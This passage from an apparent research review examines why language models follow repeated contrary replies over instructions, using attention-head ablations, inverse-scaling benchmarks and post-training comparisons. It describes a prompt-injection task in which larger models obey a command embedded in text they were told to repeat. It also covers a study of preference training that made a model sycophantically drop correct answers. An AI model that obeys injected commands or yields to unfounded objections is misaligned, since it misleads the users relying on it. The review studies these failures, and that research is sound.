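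The experiment shows that a few heads can pass on the influence of a misleading example, but not that they do so by copying. Jiao and colleagues chose the heads for their reaction to the misleading example, without testing whether they copy tokens. The model also had to infer the operation from numbers, and the misleading example conflicted with other examples rather than with an instruction.

### Heads that suppress copying

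A model might continue a pattern against instructions because the heads that normally suppress copying are too weak, even if the copying heads are no stronger than usual. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such suppressing head in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

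To find out how much of the head's work this describes, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the logits of those tokens. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

where each D measures how far the model's predictions differ from those of the intact model, on average, with the reduced head or with the head ablated. On ordinary web text, the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. It also lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would copy in repeated random text, and did so more strongly than any other head in the model.

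If a similar head operated in the "USA" and "EU" conversation, it would lower "EU" once copying heads had raised it. But "USA", the answer that follows the instruction, is also in the prompt, so the head would lower "USA" if that were ahead. Copy suppression would then narrow the lead of whichever answer was ahead, without consistently favouring the instruction. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia models. None of these models are assistants, so it is unclear how much copy suppression matters in the models that Camassa and Shiller tested.

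*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tested both sides of a conflict in models that process images and text. It identified heads that drive errors when the image and text disagree, and heads that resist those errors. In five models, on 500 examples not used to select the heads, ablating the driving heads reduced the error rate and ablating the resisting heads increased it. Ablating random heads had little effect. Ablating both groups together produced an error rate between those from ablating each group alone, often close to or above that of the intact model. An experiment on instruction-pattern conflicts that ablated both kinds of heads without distinguishing them could likewise find no improvement, even though copying contributed to the failure.

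### How an instruction loses

The interventions so far concern how models continue the pattern. Studies of how models process instructions have used two conflicting instructions, or one instruction with no conflict, rather than an instruction and a series of replies that violate it. These studies can show how a model represents an instruction it doesn't follow, but not how repeated examples override the instruction.

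In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. Some prompts put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user message. Others put both in the user message and attributed one to a majority of people and the other to a minority. Zeng measured how much each requirement's tokens directly raised or lowered the logit of the first token the model chose, through the attention heads.

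The system requirement contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. In 25.6% of the system-user prompts, the two requirements pushed the chosen token's logit in opposite directions, and the system requirement supported the chosen token in about 11% of those cases. (Zeng's caption gives this last figure as a share of all prompts, but the corresponding figure for majorities, 72%, is possible only as a share of the opposing cases.) An instruction the model doesn't follow can therefore still affect the logits, although these measurements cover only the first token and leave out indirect effects. They also depend on the token the model chose, so a model that usually obeys the user will tend to show larger contributions from the user's requirement.

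Zeng then tried to make the model obey the system message by adding a vector, the average difference between activations on the majority prompts and the system-user prompts. On a question about the capital of China, the vector shortened replies when the system asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than 30, but also when the requests were swapped, so that the system asked for the longer reply. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. However, a vector that only shortened replies would have produced the same result, and a random vector shortened them in one of the two arrangements.

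In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) and replying in plain prose, and checked the replies with a program. Without a conflict, every model met the requirements at least 94% of the time. When the system and user messages conflicted, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the most compliant model.

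A classifier using Llama's activations just before the reply predicted which side of the conflict would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each of four conflicts, averaged the directions that separated the outcomes, and added the average to the activations at layer 12. Among coherent replies, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

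Other vectors were much less effective. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%, so information that predicts the model's choice may barely influence it. Even the successful vector had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of the four conflicts. The steering result comes from one model, but it shows that an intervention can strengthen a losing instruction without removing the competing text. A similar experiment on an instruction-pattern conflict could measure how much steering the model needs to answer "USA" as the number of contrary replies grows.

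But one vector may not work for every instruction. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of three models to distinguish responses that satisfied an instruction from those that didn't. Their nine tasks included writing a given number of words, leaving out a word and using a formal tone. A classifier trained on all nine tasks was, on average, 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on individual tasks. The single-task classifiers often did poorly on other tasks, and removing the information one classifier relied on usually did little damage to another.

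Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate several skills instead of using one general mechanism for following instructions. This is plausible, but the removal test measured the accuracy of other classifiers, not whether the models still followed instructions. Another result also seems to contradict Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Before the response began, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance, even in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because some of the responses came from existing datasets. Activations before a response can contain information about what the model itself will write, but not about whether someone else's text will satisfy the instruction.

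*Weight Patching* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with interventions on six kinds of instruction. The six kinds shared a general organisation, but restoring neurons identified for one kind usually helped most with that kind. An intervention that restores "USA" therefore might not restore Russian translations. Post-training also seemed to store instruction-following more in small groups of neurons than in the attention weights. If so, researchers who study only attention heads could miss much of the mechanism for following instructions.

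### Why ablations are hard to interpret

Copying is redundant across heads, so ablating too few may do nothing. In Bajaj and colleagues' experiments on recalling lists, ablating one induction head had little effect, and ablating induction heads differed from ablating random heads only when ten were removed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports little effect from ablating one head in Llama-3.1-8B, but ablating more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns it was tested on. The paper adds that ablating induction heads easily breaks this model. The range between too few heads and too many may therefore be narrow, and it differs between tasks.

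Later heads can also compensate for an ablation. McDougall and colleagues studied this with sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply his name. When they ablated the three main heads that copy the name, heads in later layers made up some of the loss. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress. Backup heads compensated differently, by starting to copy the name themselves.

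Suppose copying heads add five logits to "EU" and suppression heads take away two. Ablating the copying heads would also remove the suppression, so "EU" would lose only three logits instead of five. If backup heads then added three logits, the ablation would appear to have no effect.

Ablation can also make the model worse at following the instruction. The heads that copy "EU" from the replies may also copy "USA" from the user's message, so switching them off could weaken both answers equally. A variant of Crosbie and Shutova's narrower intervention could avoid some of this damage by blocking the heads' attention to the "EU" replies but not to the instruction. This would still remove anything those heads contribute to inferring a task from the replies, so fewer violations wouldn't establish that the model had merely been copying words.

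Damage elsewhere in the model can make copying look stronger. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attribute this to the damaged model being worse at predicting tokens in ordinary ways, which left more room for earlier text to improve its predictions. When an instruction conflicts with a pattern, ablating random heads could similarly weaken the instruction and make the model follow the pattern more often. Compared with that baseline, copying heads would look more important than they are. Olsson and colleagues add that in models with feed-forward layers, the effects of ablating different heads don't simply add up.

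After an intervention, even replies that pass an automatic check can be broken. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied one of their vectors, the checking program counted 27.6% of replies as following the system message, although 98.3% were repetition loops. They therefore excluded broken replies from their main measure.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that a small programming choice can invalidate an ablation. The model combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer through a shared matrix. A researcher who zeroes part of the result after this step removes a mixture of many heads' contributions rather than one head's output. Huang compared this faulty method with a correct one for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task that required completing a repeated list of four words. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated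 (r = 0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

With the correct method, ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 nats on new examples. Ablating random heads lowered it by 0.03, and ablating other heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.05. But ablating the top five also affected arithmetic, and a larger run showed no significant evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.27). Three of the five were in the model's first layer, too early for an induction head, so a head can be important for copying without doing the copying itself.

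Huang also recommends measuring probabilities as well as correct answers. In a model that almost never gives the instructed phrase, such as Qwen3 235B, an ablation could greatly reduce the probability lead of "EU" over that phrase without changing any replies.

### What each explanation predicts

A weak instruction can also prevail once the copying that competes with it is removed, so researchers would need to combine ablation with changes to the conversation. For example, if ablating word-copying heads restored "USA" but left the French translations unchanged, word copying would explain the fixed phrase well but not the translations. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applied.

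| Change | Word copying | Task inference | Weak instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating heads that copy words | Instruction-following rises for fixed phrases, but much less for tasks such as translation | Little change, unless the same heads also carry information about the task | Little change, unless copying is what outweighs the instruction; strengthening the instruction should help in either case |
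| Replacing identical replies with varied ones | Instruction-following rises a lot | Little change if the varied replies make the task equally clear | Little change if the replies are equally long |
| Adding more contrary replies | Instruction-following falls over the first few replies, then levels off | It falls slowly, then steeply, and may approach zero | It falls as the instruction gets further away, even if the replies in between don't contradict it |
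| Telling the model that someone inserted the replies | Little change | Instruction-following rises a lot | It rises only if the message also repeats or reinforces the instruction |

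## How model size and pretraining change the conflict

Language models start copying from earlier text near the beginning of pretraining, long before post-training turns them into assistants. Model size has little effect on when this happens, but it has more effect on whether a model can break a pattern when asked and on how strongly memorised text competes with the prompt.

### When copying heads form

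Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads during the training of models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or about the first 1% to 2% of a large model's training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before then, their prediction error was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token roughly 1.5 times as probable, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

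To test whether the heads caused this jump, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. This let a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then showed the jump, which they otherwise never do, and larger models showed it sooner.

The jump made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the jump, models gave "Potter" a lower probability there than before, because they predicted "Dursley" again. Answering "EU" after a run of "EU" replies is a similar error, except that the model has also been instructed to answer differently.

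Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the timing:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before the heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The Pythia models were trained with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Yin and Steinhardt saw the heads after about 1,000 updates, which is compatible with this estimate because the formula gives the point when the heads begin to form.

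Adding model size to the formula did not improve its predictions (p = 0.966). The 35 models used had 50 million to 7 billion parameters, but all those above 350 million were Pythia models with the same B and C, so the evidence is weaker for larger models.

The training text matters more. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it as before. Induction head strength was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. Models therefore seem to learn copying because repetition in ordinary text reliably predicts what comes next. Şahin and colleagues' Hapax model fits this account, since it developed only one strong induction head after its training stopped rewarding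 most repetition.

The assistants that Camassa and Shiller tested have probably had copying heads for nearly all of their training, so the presence or absence of these heads is unlikely to explain the large differences between them. Olsson and colleagues did not find that larger models gained more from context between the 50th and 500th tokens, although they caution that models with the same gain may not use the same mechanism. Their models with more than 16 layers also contained a few heads that identify the token induction would copy and lower its logit. Larger models may therefore acquire more ways to suppress copying as well as more ways to copy.

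Architecture can change how much a model relies on induction heads. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers, and its developers add more by duplicating a block of existing ones. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares one of each with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, with all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer version.

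Kapl and colleagues then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, except those with function-vector scores in the top 2%. When they ablated enough heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model, both on tasks learned from examples and in predicting late tokens. Yet the looped model's best heads scored about the same as the ordinary model's, so head scores alone are not enough to judge how much a model depends on copying. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for learning tasks from examples. Kapl and colleagues did not test instructions that oppose a pattern, so their results don't show whether relying more on induction heads makes these models worse at following such instructions.

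### Breaking a pattern on request

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models get larger or train on more data. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that show this trend. They measure scale by training compute, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a "larger" model in their results may just have trained for longer.

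One winning task, Pattern Match Suppression, puts an instruction in conflict with a short pattern. The model must produce six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and the prompt supplies the first five, "A, B, A, B, A,". The correct continuation is "A". The task has 1,428 such items, and human reviewers agreed with the intended answer on every item in a random sample. McKenzie and colleagues counted whichever of the two symbols a model gave the higher probability as its answer, so guessing would score 50%.

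Most large models of 2022 and 2023 scored zero or almost zero, which means they continued the pattern almost every time. A model confused by the task would have been right about half the time. The only larger models to score above zero were GPT-4, an early fine-tuned version of GPT-4, and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had fine-tuned on model-written answers that people rated highly. The smallest models in most families also scored above zero, probably because they were worse at detecting the alternation.

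Induction heads could produce this failure only if they match more than one token. The prompt ends in a comma, and earlier commas come before "A" as often as before "B", so a head that matched the comma alone would favour neither. A head that matched "A" and the comma together would make "B" more likely. This could explain why models that were better at copying did worse.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested saved versions of Anthropic's base models from different points in training. Accuracy fell markedly at around one billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it fell later. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form slightly after the one-billion-token point in Anthropic models of similar sizes. The timings match only approximately, because each saved version had trained on about twice as many tokens as the one before. McKenzie and colleagues also did not examine any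 attention heads.

Their explanation is that the task contains an easier "distractor task", which is continuing the pattern. A very small model can neither continue the pattern nor break it, so its answers are close to random. A larger model learns to continue the pattern and is then consistently wrong. An even larger model may learn to break the pattern when asked, and its accuracy rises again. This account predicts a U-shaped curve of accuracy against model size, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. A model in the middle stage might copy too strongly, or it might give too little weight to the word "unexpectedly".

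That word is also a flaw in the task. A model could reasonably consider "C" the most unexpected ending. The scoring compares only "A" and "B", though, and such a model might still rank "B" above "A". The instruction also asks for an alternating sequence, which the correct answer breaks. People understood the instruction, so its vagueness doesn't excuse a score of zero, but some failures may reflect a different reading of the request.

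### What happened in larger and later models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four, including Pattern Match Suppression. Wei and colleagues then added one worked example to the prompt, showing a different sequence with the correct, pattern-breaking answer. These are the results for Pattern Match Suppression:

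| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| One example, drawn at random for each item | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |
| The same example for every item | 2.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The same example with written reasoning | 1.8% | 87.1% | 42.0% | 52.2% |

The curve became U-shaped with a random example, but even the largest model did worse than chance. A fixed example barely improved performance. It contained a run of six asterisks followed by five "@" signs, rather than alternating single symbols. Random examples may have resembled the items that followed them more often. If so, the largest model was relying more on a similar example than on an understanding of the instruction.

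Written reasoning raised accuracy far more in the three larger models. Wei and colleagues call the trend positive, but their figures show the 8-billion-parameter model well ahead of both larger ones. For these replies, they checked the answer the model wrote instead of comparing two probabilities.

By 2025 the contest's tasks had become much easier for language models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of them, varying how long each model reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Pattern Match Suppression, and most of the models were nearly perfect at every reasoning length on Repetitive Algebra and another task with misleading examples.

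The near-zero scores on Pattern Match Suppression therefore applied to the models of 2022 and 2023 and were not a lasting limit. But Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning, not the size of the model, so their results do not show that size fixed the problem. Longer reasoning also sometimes reduced accuracy. On simple counting questions that they padded with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Breaking a pattern of a few symbols is also much easier than resisting 50 contrary replies, which many of the models in Camassa and Shiller's 2026 tests still failed to do.

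### Which earlier answer a model repeats

Repetitive Algebra tests how models respond when earlier answers disagree. The prompt contains nine simple equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, and a final equation whose answer is again 39. A model goes wrong if it repeats the most recent answer, 35, instead of the most common one.

The effect of scale on accuracy varied between model families. Accuracy fell with scale in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic models, whose larger versions showed a surprisingly strong preference for the most recent answer in the prompt. It rose from 22% in the smallest PaLM model to 91% in the largest, and GPT-4 was almost perfect. Good scores are hard to interpret because a model can reach the correct answer, 39, either by solving the equation or by copying.

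The earlier illustration of a single copying head gave every copy of "EU" the same match score. With equal scores, nine copies of 39 would easily outweigh one copy of 35, so the failures show that some models evidently weight earlier answers unequally. Position may not be the only reason. In McKenzie and colleagues' example, the last two equations use the letter "c" and the first nine use "a", so a head that matched the wording just before the answer would favour 35. The numbers in the final equation also appear in one of the first nine, so a head that matched those numbers would favour 39.

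An experimenter could test whether the latest reply has extra influence by inserting a long run of "EU" replies in the "USA" and "EU" conversation, then a single "USA". If it does, that one reply, which follows the instruction, could undo the effect of the many that break it.

Examples can also mislead a model without giving it an answer to copy. In Hindsight Neglect, another of the contest's tasks, the prompt contains ten examples of judging whether a bet was a good decision. In all of them, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Most small models scored near chance, while many larger ones fell below it because they judged the bet by its outcome. The larger models had probably inferred the wrong rule, since the examples contain both "yes" and "no" answers and repeating a common answer wouldn't explain the errors. PaLM's accuracy fell from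 47% in the smallest model to 20% in the next, then rose to 88% in the largest.

### When models copy too little

Resisting Correction tests whether models can repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt gives the instruction and a few examples, then a sentence with a small error, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the error instead of copying it. Since the instruction and the examples both call for copying, ablating induction heads should make this failure worse.

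The training curves support this contrast. At around one billion tokens, when accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression collapsed, accuracy on Resisting Correction jumped in most of the Anthropic models. The simplest explanation is that the models became better at copying, which helped on Resisting Correction, where the instruction was to copy, and hurt on Pattern Match Suppression, where it was to break a pattern. This is still a correlation, but a general improvement or decline in the models would not have moved accuracy on the two tasks in opposite directions.

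Memo Trap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a familiar saying. For example, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The models learned the "fonder" ending from their training data. Copying from the context would favour the correct answer, because "heavy" is in the prompt and "fonder" is not.

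Redefine works similarly. It might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. McKenzie and colleagues attribute all three failures to a strong prior: larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. The PaLM results show how much one worked example changed this:

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
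| Resisting Correction | Standard | 93% | 73% | 77% | 83% |
| Resisting Correction | One more example | 95% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| Memo Trap | Standard | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| Memo Trap | One example | 56% | 38% | 44% | 58% |
| Redefine | Standard | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% |
| Redefine | One example | 65% | 68% | 67% | 69% |

The largest model gained between 16 and 25 percentage points from a single example that followed the instruction. Sensitivity to examples makes models break instructions when the examples contradict them, but it helps models follow instructions when the examples comply. Memo Trap remained difficult for some later models. In Gema and colleagues' tests, o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning.

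Kapl and colleagues observed a similar competition between memory and context in small models that label handwritten characters. Each model could get the label from the examples in its context or from what it had memorized in training. The models learned to use the examples early in training, but this ability declined as they memorized the labels. The grown and looped models kept more of this ability than an ordinary model of the same depth, and memorized fewer labels. Longer training can therefore make a model rely less on its context, at least when memory also supplies the answer.

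In Prompt Injection, the last task in this group, models abandon a pattern because of an instruction. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence and to ignore any commands in them, and gives several examples. The final sentence is itself a command. Mid-sized models learned to follow the examples, but beyond a certain amount of training compute, performance worsened as models began to obey the command. They followed this newer instruction even though the earlier instruction and the examples both called for repeating or capitalising it. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the instruction comes before the pattern, so order may account for part of the pattern's advantage there.

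### Parameters, training data and post-training

The smallest and largest models in a family often differ in more than size. PaLM's 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three were each trained on 780 billion. On four of the six tasks with U-shaped curves, all or most of the initial fall in accuracy came between the smallest model and the next, so the extra data could explain the fall as well as the extra parameters could.

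The three larger PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same data. Increasing their size did not make them consistently better or worse at following the prompt. From 8 to 540 billion parameters, with the standard prompts, accuracy rose by 51 percentage points on Repetitive Algebra, 10 on Resisting Correction and 7 on Memo Trap. It fell by 21 points on Redefine and stayed at zero on Pattern Match Suppression.

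Checkpoints of Anthropic's base models isolate the effect of more training data at a fixed size. Performance on Pattern Match Suppression got worse with training at every size. The larger models first improved and then declined on Memo Trap and Redefine, which is consistent with their learning to use the prompt early and memorising more training text later.

The best comparison for post-training is between GPT-3 and its fine-tuned counterpart, which came in the same four sizes. Fine-tuning raised some scores on Pattern Match Suppression above zero, but it made scores on Resisting Correction fall more steeply as size increased. Anthropic's fine-tuned models also declined more steeply on Resisting Correction, but they didn't improve on Pattern Match Suppression. McKenzie and colleagues tested them without the dialogue format used in their training, which may have lowered their scores. GPT-4's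 results can't be used to separate the effects of size and training, because McKenzie and colleagues had no information about either.

Newer models show no simple effect of size either. Entrainment by whole sentences weakens modestly as models grow, and in Camassa and Shiller's experiments general ability did not reliably predict resistance to a pattern. In both model families that they tested at different sizes, the larger model followed the instruction less often with fixed phrases. In the task-based conditions, the larger Gemma-3 did slightly better and the larger Qwen3 did worse. These differences are small compared with those among the three 70-billion-parameter models, whose rates of following the instruction with fixed phrases ranged from 2% to 99%.

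## What post-training and written reasoning change

Post-training can matter far more than size. Nous Research built Hermes-4 70B on the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so both started with the same copying heads. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments with fixed phrases, Llama followed the instruction 89% of the time and Hermes 2%. Post-training probably caused most of this gap, either by changing the copying heads or by changing what competes with them.

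### One model after each stage of training

Camassa and Shiller also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it followed the instruction 4% of the time, both with fixed phrases and with tasks. Preference training raised the rate to 11% with fixed phrases and 22% with tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did not raise either rate further.

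Preference training delayed the failure but did not prevent it. After a single contrary reply, it raised the instruction-following rate from 43% to 85% with fixed phrases and from 30% to 94% with tasks. But by the 16th contrary reply, the rate with fixed phrases had fallen to zero for all three versions. Camassa and Shiller conclude that preference training produces the largest gain of the three stages, but they didn't test the base model, so they can't say how much supervised fine-tuning contributed.

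One possible reason for the gain is the training data. Ettinger and colleagues included 10,000 preference pairs from multi-turn conversations, where the better and worse versions differ only in the last reply. They had no dedicated set of this kind in supervised fine-tuning. The pairs may have taught the model to judge its next reply separately from the earlier ones, but the earlier replies weren't designed to break an instruction.

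The reinforcement learning stage included 38,000 prompts where the model earned rewards for meeting stated constraints. This stage raised the model's score on IFBench, which tests this skill, from 36.3 to 39.7, but didn't change its resistance to contrary replies, so the two skills seem partly separate. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changed the vectors that OLMo 2 models form from instructions.

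Whether preference training makes a model resist or follow its context depends on the preference pairs. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, gave models passages that contradicted facts the models had learned. After preference training on similar conflicts, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the passage 96% of the time, up from 59%. On a different set of conflicts, preference training gained 9 percentage points, supervised fine-tuning on conflicts gained 6, and five kinds of reinforcement learning gained less than 4. The ranking resembles OLMo's, but here the training made the model follow its context more.

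Preference training unintentionally made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected without giving evidence. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate rose from 12% to 32% and stayed there after reinforcement learning. Almost none of the training pairs showed a user correcting the model. The increase came mainly from the choice of models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the preferred replies, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%.

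OLMo's resistance to patterns might have a similar origin. If the larger Qwen model resists contrary replies better than the smaller one, training could have passed that difference on to OLMo even if no training pair showed a conflict. Blank and colleagues did not test this.

### Two versions of Llama

Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but had more instruction tuning. With fixed phrases, it followed the instruction 99% of the time, compared with 89% for Llama 3.1. With tasks, the rates were 70% and 57%. The difference was largest in long conversations. After 50 contrary replies with fixed phrases, Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 49% of the time.

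Camassa and Shiller suggest that the extra tuning helped tasks in particular. The average gains were 13 points for tasks and 10 for fixed phrases, which hardly supports this, especially since Llama 3.1 had little room to improve with fixed phrases. They had no checkpoints from between the two releases, so they couldn't identify which change in training helped. The extra tuning also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 was already so resistant to repeated phrases.

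### Instructions that agree with what a model has learned

The content of the instruction also matters. In Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when asked for a true or friendly phrase, such as "The earth is round", but 6% of the time when asked for a false or unfriendly one. Llama 3.3 showed almost no gap.

The table gives the gap in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model followed the instruction more often when the instructed behaviour was the true or friendly one. The task figures cover only the two conditions about liking or disliking being helpful.

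| Model | Fixed phrases | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +81 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +36 |
| GPT-5.2 | +22 | +48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +11 | −18 |
| Kimi K2 | +4 | −51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | −12 |
| Mean of all 13 models | +12 | +4 |

Copying alone shouldn't produce a gap, because a copying head should promote "flat" as readily as "round". The gap suggests that the model's learned preference for one of the answers also affects its output, along with the instruction and the pattern. This preference supports the instruction in one condition and the pattern in the other. Claude Opus 4.6's averages imply that it followed the instruction about 60% of the time in the neutral "USA" and "EU" condition. That rate falls between its rates in the other two conditions, as expected if a learned preference contributes to the gap.

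Even a weak preference could have a large effect. In the earlier illustration of a single copying head, the instruction added 6 logits, and copying added 4.4 logits after one contrary reply, 5.4 after two, and never more than 7.05. Suppose the model also has a learned preference worth 1.5 logits for "round". An instruction to say "round" then has a total of 7.5 logits behind it and never fails, while an instruction to say "flat" has a net 4.5 and fails after two contrary replies. If the instruction added 10 logits, the model would always follow it in both conditions, and if it added only 2, it would fail in both after one contrary reply. Llama 3.3's tiny gap is therefore compatible with a preference as strong as Claude's.

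The preference might also affect what a model infers about the instruction. Few users want an assistant to keep saying "I hate being helpful", so a model could reasonably need less evidence to conclude that such an instruction was a mistake. Camassa and Shiller attribute the gap to values that models acquired in post-training, but a base model may also assign a higher probability to "The earth is round". The tasks also show no general preference for friendliness, since Claude's gap nearly disappeared and Kimi K2 followed the instruction much more often when it had to express a dislike of being helpful.

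### The same heads before and after post-training

Several comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-training mostly adjusts existing heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option. Some cues were user opinions, and others resembled inserted replies, such as a fake earlier answer attributed to the model or an example with a wrong label. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads produced on the same prompt without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, compared with at most 8% for random heads.

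These heads already existed in the base models, which often followed cues in plain text. In chat format, most of the base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The resulting model followed cues in chats at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Learning to answer in chat format can therefore be enough to make a model easier to mislead in chats.

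Gupta and colleagues found that the final reinforcement learning stage in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. They measured changes in probability, which can grow without changing the reply, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with the OLMo 3.1 result, where the same kind of training made no difference to pattern-following.

Post-training can also reduce the influence of context. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. After one short statement, the base models gave the false answer 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a longer, more detailed passage made the same claim, the tuned models gave the false answer 88% to 99% of the time. Largely the same heads mattered before and after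 tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most promoted the context made the base models follow it much less.

In these two studies, the context competes with a fact or an answer the model already knows. An instruction is part of the context, so reducing the influence of context in general might weaken the instruction as well as the pattern. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some evidence that post-training gives explicit statements more weight. When the prompt stated how common something was, six base models adjusted their answers less than the statement warranted, and most of their post-trained versions adjusted more.

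### Turning reasoning on

Written reasoning made a larger difference than any of OLMo's training stages. Camassa and Shiller tested GPT-5.2 and Hermes-4 70B with reasoning on and off and scored only the final reply.

| Model | Fixed-phrase rate | Crossing point | Task rate | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 17% | 2 | 57% | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 64% | never | 92% | never |
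| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning off | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning on | 68% | 31 | 60% | 22 |

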